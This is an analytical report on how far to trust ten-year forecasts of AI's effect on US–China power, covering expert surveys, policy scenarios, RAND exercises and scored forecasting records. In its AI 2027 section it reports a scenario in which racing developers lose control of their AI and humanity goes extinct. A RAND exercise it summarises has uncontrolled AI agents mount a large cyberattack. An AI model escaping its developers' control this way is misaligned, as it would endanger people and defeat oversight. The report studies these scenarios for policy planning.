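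In the panel's economic forecast, 58% put China on top in 2036 and 33% the United States. But economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin write in the Atlantic Council's report that the experts are "very likely wrong". American output was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and at 2025 growth rates China would not catch up until 2041. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg's economists expected China to overtake the United States in the early 2030s, but in 2023 they moved the date to the mid-2040s. Some respondents may have been repeating the older forecast.

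Other respondents may have meant something else by "top economic power". Lipsky and Yin convert each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy has been larger than America's for years. Respondents could also have been thinking of manufacturing or trade.

### How much the answers move in a year

The Atlantic Council repeats many of its survey questions, so readers can check how stable the answers are. The share of respondents who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48% in the 2024 survey to 22% a year later.

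The two ten-year periods share nine years, so the change of dates can't account for much of the fall. The fall looks more like a change in the panel's mood or membership than a response to news about each case, because it occurred across such different cases. The share expecting terrorists to use a nuclear weapon fell from 19% to 8%, and the share expecting Israel to do so fell from 12% to 5%. The nuclear policy specialist Amy Woolf suggests that people had become less worried about Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. That might explain some of the fall, but the war has little to do with nuclear use by terrorists or Israel.

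Other answers changed less between the two surveys. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years, and slightly more than 40% did in the next survey. Among the later survey's respondents who expected one, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the nearby seas.

Since only 22% of the 2025 panel expected nuclear use, at least 18% must have expected a world war among great powers in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. These respondents seem to believe that nuclear deterrence can fail to prevent a war and still limit it. If they are right, an advantage in conventional weapons would matter more than it would if such a war were likely to turn nuclear.

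### What security practitioners expect

IST's respondents had more direct experience of government. Of the 111 people who completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% had worked for the US government, half of them for ten years or more. Their median date for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median for the transition to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen.

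On those medians, superintelligence would arrive after the ten-year window closes, and any work to turn it into weapons would come later still. Planners have reason not to rely too heavily on these dates. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the dates by which they thought the event 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2032. The researchers kept their 50% dates and discarded the other two. But a planner worried about an early surprise needs the 10% date, which some of these experienced officials evidently found hard to give.

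Of the respondents, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% thought it would reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. Most of the remaining 12% said it would depend on other things, including which country had the advantage. That answer fits the theory of preventive attack better than a plain yes or no, because a country that is falling behind has more reason to strike than one that is ahead.

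Among the 42 people who answered IST's questions on nuclear weapons, 76% expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. Their main fear was an accidental launch, caused by a faulty AI warning or a misread signal, rather than a disarming strike. A state could face the risk of an accidental launch even without a lead over its rival.

The practitioners are most convincing about their own institutions, because they have watched the Pentagon buy and use technology but have no comparable experience of superintelligence. When IST asked what would hold back military use of AI, about a quarter of the answers were about slow, outdated procurement. Others were about data scattered across systems that can't exchange it, and a shortage of staff who understand AI. One respondent argued that the armed forces that learned fastest would win even with slightly worse AI. These answers are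 evidence that turning AI into military power will take time.

### Whose expectations these are

CFR invited its members and a network of partner institutes to take its survey. Of the 232 respondents who gave personal details, 84% were in North America and 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Everyone in IST's survey was in the United States. The Atlantic Council's survey reached citizens of 72 countries, but only one respondent was a citizen of China.

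Answers varied by nationality. Aylward and colleagues found that 76% of respondents from the Global South expected China to be the top economic power in 2036, against 54% of the others. For the strongest military power, 60% of the Global South group expected the United States, against 76% of the others. More than half of the Global South group came from Latin America and the Caribbean, so even this comparison provides little evidence about opinion in Asia.

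In CFR's survey, 73% of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly. Their actual expertise is hard to judge because nobody tested it, and one person's four may be another's two. A career diplomat may be well placed to judge whether a treaty is likely but less able to judge whether scaling laws will hold, a technical question that may affect the answer to CFR's main question.

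People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about it. IST recruited respondents through professional contacts and people those contacts suggested, and it acknowledges that its sample probably includes too many people who consider AI important. The survey had the support of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without proof that it would be safe. Neither fact makes the answers wrong, but the 54% figure can't be generalized to American officials as a whole.

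Surveying more people would give a better picture of what officials believe now, but it wouldn't show what 2036 will be like. Officials may act on their beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong. However, these surveys contain almost no evidence about what leaders in Beijing expect.

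## Scenarios and policy exercises

Survey respondents say what they expect to happen, while scenario writers make some assumptions and work out what would follow. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that a Chinese lab will steal a leading American model by the end of 2028 at 15%. A scenario writer might start from the theft and trace how long the American lead would survive it, without claiming that the theft will happen.

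A scenario can be useful even if it is improbable, just as a city plans for a large earthquake without expecting one this year. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, offers five scenarios in *The future of AI*, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can look for policies that work in all of them. Negele and colleagues similarly asked whether early AGI was plausible and important enough for Europe to make it a "serious planning scenario", without trying to predict a precise date.

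Scenario writers also choose how fast things happen. Anyone using a scenario to think about 2036 should identify the step at which a lead in AI becomes an advantage over rival powers, and check how much time the writer has allowed for it.

### Eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that most AI policy advice depends on unstated answers to three questions. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

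- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", hitting limits for a while and remaining much better at some things, such as coding, than at others, such as judgement?
- Is catching up easy, through theft, distillation or clever use of older chips, or hard, because a follower needs the same hardware, data and expertise?
- Is China racing to build the best models, or concentrating on using AI while it waits to copy American advances?

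With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

In World One, superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might then have to consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money, great secrecy and wartime-style powers over industry. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect its models from theft and sabotage. If it reached superintelligence first, it might have little time to decide whether to stop others from doing the same. A planner in this world should care most about the months just before and after superintelligence arrives, and a programme that produced results in 2036 could easily be too late.

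In World Seven, China is also racing, but AI stays bounded and is easy to copy. No country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long, so secrecy achieves little and the advantage goes to whoever sells and installs AI fastest. The United States would help its companies build data centres and networks abroad, with money from its Development Finance Corporation, and might give away safe versions of important systems. The useful horizon is much longer here, because a country that builds its infrastructure around one supplier's systems may keep them for many years.

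The value of export controls changes a good deal across the four worlds in which China races.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | World One: tighten them to the limit | World Three: they may buy time, but are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| Bounded AI | World Five: keep them, without obstructing American sales to other countries | World Seven: they help less and could even backfire |

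The Biden administration introduced the main controls on AI chips while Sullivan was in office, so he has a reason to think well of them. His concession that they would do little good in some of these worlds is therefore more persuasive.

The essay contains no probabilities, but its authors want governments to supply them. Suppose a planner gives superintelligence a 40% chance, and thinks catching up is as likely to be hard as easy and that China is as likely to race as not. If the three answers were independent, World One would have a probability of

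0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

Whether superintelligence is possible, whether catching up is hard, and whether China races probably aren't independent questions. Sullivan and Feldman point out that China's choice will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. If the planner thinks China would race in 80% of the cases where superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard, the probability of World One rises to 16%.

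She would then take the most likely world as her base case and test each policy against it. Sullivan and Feldman also want her to guard against the most dangerous worlds, even if they are unlikely, and to know which policies she could reverse. By that standard, better security at AI labs is an easier decision than a Manhattan Project. The security would be largely wasted in World Seven, but it would cost much less.

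The framework's main weakness for a ten-year forecast is that its worlds have no dates. AI could be bounded until 2033 and then advance to superintelligence. By then the United States might have given its models away, the policy recommended for World Seven, and be unable to take them back when World One began. Sullivan and Feldman expect governments to revise the framework as evidence comes in, and they suggest that intelligence agencies watch for signs that the answer to each question is changing, but this helps only with policies a government can still change.

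### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND had published its own eight scenarios a few months earlier in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They tested and revised their scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose the scenarios for the size of their impact rather than their probability.

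Pavel and colleagues sorted their scenarios by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or is never built. Sullivan and Feldman start from causes, whereas Pavel and colleagues start from an outcome and look for the assumptions that would produce it. Each outcome gets two scenarios by design, so the scenario count does not imply that the United States has a one-in-four chance of coming out ahead.

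The clearest American success is "The New '90s", named after the decade when the United States had no rival. In the scenario, America's rivals build AGI more than a year after it does and are years behind in putting AGI to use. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which makes the economy grow and strengthens the armed forces. A shortage of chips could explain why the lead widens after AGI is built, since a country needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. But Pavel and colleagues don't say how many years the Americans need, which would determine whether the scenario could happen by 2036.

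China does best in "Authoritarian Advantage", where its strength comes from spreading AI widely through its society and selling surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad. The United States in that scenario struggles with unemployment and disinformation at home. In "Cold War 2", the two countries end up roughly equal, which also counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its lead.

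In the scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees a growing American lead in AI and fears that it will fall behind for good. It might then threaten military action to take Taiwan, before the United States has gained an advantage from its lead. Pavel and colleagues compare China's reasoning to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, but note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy.

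RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income. The interviews are a more likely source of bias than the funding. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly to AI experts, who may have emphasised technology over other things that shape world politics.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) has a much shorter horizon and argues for specific policies. Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist by 2028. In its preferred scenario, Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the other, Washington fails to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

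The evidence for this is mostly about chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company argues that a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips grows into a lasting lead in AI.

Anthropic says a government could deploy a new capability in "weeks, not years", whether for autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms. Deployment is the step that turns the lead into a military advantage, and it is the most doubtful one. Weeks may be realistic for new software, but armed forces would need far longer to build any new drones, satellites or interceptors.

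In Anthropic's less favourable scenario, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but China puts them to use faster, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. The same could happen with a longer American lead if China put AI to use even faster.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors and promote sales of American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes Anthropic's argument as a stark choice between securing the American lead in computing power and letting authoritarian governments set the rules. That choice of scenarios favours Anthropic's conclusion, though the company's interest doesn't make the argument wrong. It leaves out the possibilities that China stays close despite tighter controls, or that the American lead grows even if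 Washington does nothing.

Even if controls tripled the chance of an American lead of more than a year, from 10% to 30%, such a lead would still be unlikely. A reader who knew only Anthropic's two scenarios would probably expect controls to determine whether the United States gets that lead.

The scenarios also differ on how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and neither is evidence of what would happen. Anthropic describes such a lead as a powerful deterrent to aggression, while in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" a similar lead provokes it.

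### AI 2027

The most detailed of these stories is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company automates its research, China steals one of its models, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 with China only a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the Americans keep racing and lose control of their AI, and humanity is extinct by about 2030. In the other, they slow down long enough to build systems they can control, and the United States comes out ahead.

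In the scenario, the lead in AI turns into power when superintelligent AI designs robots and factories, which then build more of both. Governments create special economic zones to remove obstacles, and the new industry is growing rapidly within about a year, a much faster build-up than any past industrial mobilisation. The scenario attributes this speed to superintelligent managers, who would waste much less time than human ones. Nobody can test that claim yet, and most of the scenario's military consequences depend on it.

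Unlike the other scenarios, *AI 2027* was meant to be close to a forecast, and its authors called it their best guess at the time. They have since moved their dates later and then earlier again. They also wanted to change what happens, and the story with the terrible ending is a warning. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

| Scenario | How the lead becomes an advantage | Time allowed |
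|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman, World One | The first country with superintelligence strengthens its position or stops others from reaching it | A narrow window of unstated length |
| Pavel and colleagues, "The New '90s" | AGI speeds up research, then economic growth and military development | Not stated, though rivals are years behind in using AGI |
| Anthropic, American lead | The United States fields new capabilities before China has comparable models | Weeks, within a lead of 12 to 24 months |
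| *AI 2027* | Superintelligent AI builds a robot economy | About a year |

In every row, the writers assumed the timing rather than deriving it. If the robot economy in *AI 2027* took eight years to develop and everything else stayed the same, the advantage would arrive in 2035, and China would have much more time to respond.

### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND has also put people into scenarios and watched what they do. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise that RAND ran six times in early 1995, about a conflict with Iran that involved attacks on information systems. RAND had earlier used the format for nuclear proliferation. Rich Girven, who helps run the AGI version, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025. RAND has since run hundreds, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

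*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for ten to 16 people. They usually play the president's most senior security advisers, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

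RAND's "Two Moonshots", which it ran six times, is the exercise closest to the question of a strategic advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted the government's help.

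The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two common definitions. One is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, and the other emphasises AI that can rapidly become superhuman. An adviser using the first definition might expect the company's system to spread through the economy over several years, and recommend careful tests and a plan for adoption. An adviser using the second might believe that the United States had weeks before the system improved beyond anything China could match. The two could accept the same intelligence report and still disagree completely about what the president should do.

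Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. No one in the exercise could determine whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, and the players wanted the government to be able to work this out quickly.

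The players in RAND's exercises include analysts as well as senior officials. In the four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which AI agents that nobody controls carry out a huge cyberattack, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. A later scenario about an AI-designed virus had 119 players over ten runs, drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). The research's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors do not influence its findings.

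Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are most useful for that purpose. Six runs of "Two Moonshots" are good evidence that advisers would argue about definitions in a real crisis, and that a government should settle on some in advance. The runs are not evidence that China will start such a programme. They also can't show how advisers would respond to a slow shift in power between now and 2036, because every player has to make a recommendation within two hours.

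### When a story seems too likely

A good scenario has specific people, dates and decisions, which make it easier to believe. But each added detail makes the scenario less probable, because one more thing has to come true.

At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the same suspension plus an invasion. But the analysts' average estimate was 0.47% for the version that mentioned an invasion and 0.14% for the version that didn't. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations,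 which made the break seem more likely.

A long scenario about AI has the same effect many times over. Suppose a story depends on six steps in a row, and a reader thinks each one 80% likely given those before it. The whole story then has a probability of

0.80⁶ = 0.26, or 26%,

although she never came to a step she doubted.

An outcome can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. China could catch up by stealing a model, distilling one, building better chips or finding a new method, and a scenario describes only one of these routes. If ten scenarios each had a 3% chance and no two could both happen, the outcome they shared would have a 30% chance. The exact events of *AI 2027* were always very unlikely, but that is weak evidence about the chance of superintelligence within a few years of its dates.

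People also underestimate the probability of unfamiliar events. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the surprise at Pearl Harbor that "what looks strange is thought improbable". An official who has never considered losing a nuclear deterrent to AI may give it no probability. A vivid story can correct that, but it may also lead the official to overestimate the probability.

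To avoid being swayed by a scenario, a planner can write down a probability for each step before reading the ending, and can ask for a second, equally careful scenario in which events go differently. Anthropic and *AI 2027* each provide two endings, but within each pair, very powerful AI arrives on the same date. Readers naturally compare the endings and may never question that date. A scenario in which that AI arrives in 2034, after China has had eight more years to build its own chips, would test more of a ten-year plan's assumptions.

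## How accurate ten-year forecasts have been

Nobody can check a probability for 2036 until that year, so a planner deciding how far to trust one has to look at how similar forecasts turned out. Few people have kept track of those results.

### Why nobody can score most old forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes long-range forecasts about its grants, wanted to know how accurate such forecasts tend to be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes searching on its behalf for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He read earlier studies, collected old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but learned little of value.

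Much of the difficulty in judging old forecasts comes from vague wording. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also predicted a central data store with "wide access", and the decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The true figure was slightly lower, at about 370.

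Many claims about AI and world power are worded as vaguely as the forecasts from 1964. If someone predicts that the United States will have "a strategic advantage" by 2036, two honest judges could later disagree about whether it has one. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to name something observable, such as China giving up a stated demand under threat.

Even a precise forecast is hard to grade without a probability. A forecaster who is right half the time was overconfident if they were 90% sure of each prediction, but well calibrated if they were 50% sure. Muehlhauser rarely found probabilities or a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone had planned to check their predictions.

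He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock had asked people for probabilities on carefully worded questions, but in 2019 the answers to most of the 25-year questions were not yet known.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful, since she can achieve it by giving every case the average rate. Tetlock therefore uses the Brier score, which also rewards her for telling likely cases from unlikely ones:

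score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose ten countries might build nuclear weapons within a decade, and one of them does. A forecaster who gave every country 10% is perfectly calibrated, and her average score is

(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.09.

A colleague gave 60% to the country that built the weapons and 5% to each of the others. His average is

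(0.4² + 9 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 = 0.018.

One forecaster scores better than the other because he knew which country to worry about. Under this scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, so neither could expect to gain by reporting anything else.

### Judgments from 1988 and 1997

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, after a verifiable test, within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

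Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 counted as specialists on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent roughly a minute on each country.

| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Always predicting no change | Always giving the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
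| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

At ten years, both groups beat both simple methods, even though the method in the last column uses the true average rate, which nobody knew at the time. The specialists' error was half the generalists' on nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on borders. Specialists had given an average probability of 62% to the countries that went on to test a nuclear weapon within ten years and 4% to the others, while generalists had given 44% and 6%. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, over any of the three periods, one appeared 77% of the time, compared with 55% for generalists.

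These results are good evidence that some people can forecast some things ten years ahead, which sceptics had doubted, but weaker evidence about how large the skill is. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold, so the specialists' success consists largely of having worried about those three countries. The statistical test treats each country and period as a separate case, 126 in all, but a single decision by Pakistan's government settled several of them. The answer scale also went up in steps of 10%, so someone who thought an event 3% likely had to answer zero, as 65% of all answers did.

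Many participants also raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over five years becomes

1 − (1 − 0.20)² = 0.36, or 36%,

over ten. Most people who started at 10% or more ended up below the figure that this formula gives, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it. A planner can make the same check on an AI forecaster by asking for both 2031 and 2036. The yearly risk from AI probably isn't constant, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask for an explanation and not proof of a mistake.

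### Bombs and borders

The journal that published the study also printed commentaries and a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. The reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the average 25-year forecasts by country.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Tested a weapon by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
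| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggests that generalists reasoned from a broad theory in which any threatened state that can build a bomb eventually will. That would explain why they thought Saudi Arabia and Taiwan were more likely to build one than the specialists did. Specialists also knew what held such countries back, including domestic politics and the threat of sanctions. But the specialists were more worried about Iran than the generalists were, which doesn't fit this explanation. If Iran had tested a weapon, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger.

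In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast thinks building a bomb is technical enough that people who follow the subject only in the news will misread it, usually by thinking a bomb is easier to build than it is. Border disputes need less technical knowledge, so a well-informed outsider can follow them nearly as well as a specialist.

Treisman (2024) offers the most general explanation in *What is predictable?*. Expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody can see them. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs certain materials and skills, and leaders who think the bomb is worth the punishment, so a specialist can check each country for these conditions. Borders, however, change in many different ways, so understanding Quebec is little help in forecasting whether Eritrea's borders will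 change.

The arrival of an AI capability is somewhat like proliferation, since it depends on chips, money and research that outsiders can partly measure. Whether one country gains lasting power over another is more like a border question, because the leader might lose its lead to theft, fail to use it, or frighten its rival into a war. On Treisman's account, even the best-informed people may have little advantage in forecasting such an outcome.

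AI is harder to forecast than either of Tetlock's subjects, nuclear proliferation and border changes. He and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over ten years, about nine in ten of the nuclear and border questions ended with no change, so a participant could do fairly well by predicting very little change. A 2016 forecast that AI would stay much the same for ten years would have been badly wrong. The nuclear specialists could also study four decades of countries that had built the bomb or given up, whereas AI forecasters have no past case of a country using AGI to overpower a rival.

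The good scores also depend on no catastrophe having happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. There was no attack, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if there had been one by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on their nuclear war forecasts, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at 1% will look accurate every year until someone gains one.

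For disasters of this kind, they recommend a logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6, and one who gave it 10% scores half that, 2.3. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81.

### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and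 three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same rapid improvement in language models caused all four errors, so they are closer to one error than to four separate ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend, though the group's median forecast did much better than its typical member.

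Surveys of AI researchers show a similar lean towards late dates. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, researchers' combined answer gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Nobody can score those dates yet, but a shift of 13 years in one year suggests that the researchers had been slow to change their minds before ChatGPT.

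In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Forecasters can also reason well and still get the date wrong. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report of 2020 used comparisons such as the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's disputed assumptions have held up, but that its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. That verdict relies on newer forecasts, so it could also turn out to be wrong.

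Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes his own mistakes when he scores forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. He finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

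*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that erred in the same direction as the company heads. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. A development the scenario expected in two years would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted speed, or 30 months at 80%, the midpoint of the August range. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, had found events only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025.

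The results behind the 65% varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. By contrast, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by averaging the results within each category of prediction and then combining the categories. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They were grading their own predictions, though they published the individual results and chose the less flattering method.

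| Forecasters | Subject | Direction and size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Four AI results by 2025 | Too slow: gave 9.7% on average to what happened |
| Subject experts, 2022 | The same four results | Too slow: gave 24.6% on average |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Solving a famous mathematics problem | Too slow by about 28 years |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath score | Too slow by more than three years |
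| AI company heads | Various capabilities | Too fast by up to a year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Measurable progress to mid-2026 | Too fast: reality moved at 65% to 90% of the predicted speed |

None of these groups has been tested over ten years. The table also covers a period in which AI progress sped up, which makes anyone who expects fast progress look more accurate than they otherwise would.

### What a probability for 2036 is worth

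Very low probabilities about AI capability need the most correction. Suppose a superforecaster gives some capability a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. A planner who remembers the Mathematical Olympiad might allow a one-in-five chance that the forecaster has misjudged the whole field, and think 40% would be a better figure in that case. Her own estimate is then

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 40% = 9.6%.

She made up the one-in-five and 40% figures, but most reasonable values would still put her forecast well above 2%. The same reasoning would lower a forecast of 98%.

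A probability that one country will have a lasting advantage deserves less weight, because nobody has graded a set of forecasts like it. A policymaker could start from the record of past technological leads and move part of the way towards the forecast. If history suggests 10% and the forecaster gives 40%, weighting them equally produces 25%, while giving the forecast a weight of only a quarter produces 17.5%. If a programme is worth its cost at 25% but not at 17.5%, the decision depends on a finer distinction than anyone has shown they can make ten years ahead. A difference between 5% and 50% is large enough to take seriously.

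Many forecasts about AI and power also come with a condition, such as "if the United States builds superintelligence first". Poast thinks good forecasts in international relations should have this form. His example is John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast calls the forecast "quite accurate". That is too generous, because a forecast is untested if its condition is never met. If the forecaster also gives a probability for the condition, that probability can still be scored.

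The evidence so far suggests that people who were right about AI capability are not necessarily reliable about its effects. The forecasters Todd examined mostly underestimated how fast capability would improve, yet most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had raised their economic forecasts as AI's test scores rose would have been less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

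The same gap appears in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays. It rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that open models would fade. This error matters more to his argument than a wrong prediction about test scores would, because an American lead is worth less if China can download, or release, a model only months behind the best.

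In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. A prominent critic called his forecast "pure fantasy" at the time. His success is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do in 2030, but it is very weak evidence about whether a country with that AI could find every Chinese submarine, or whether China would wait while it searched.

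## How analysts separate near-term from decade-scale risks

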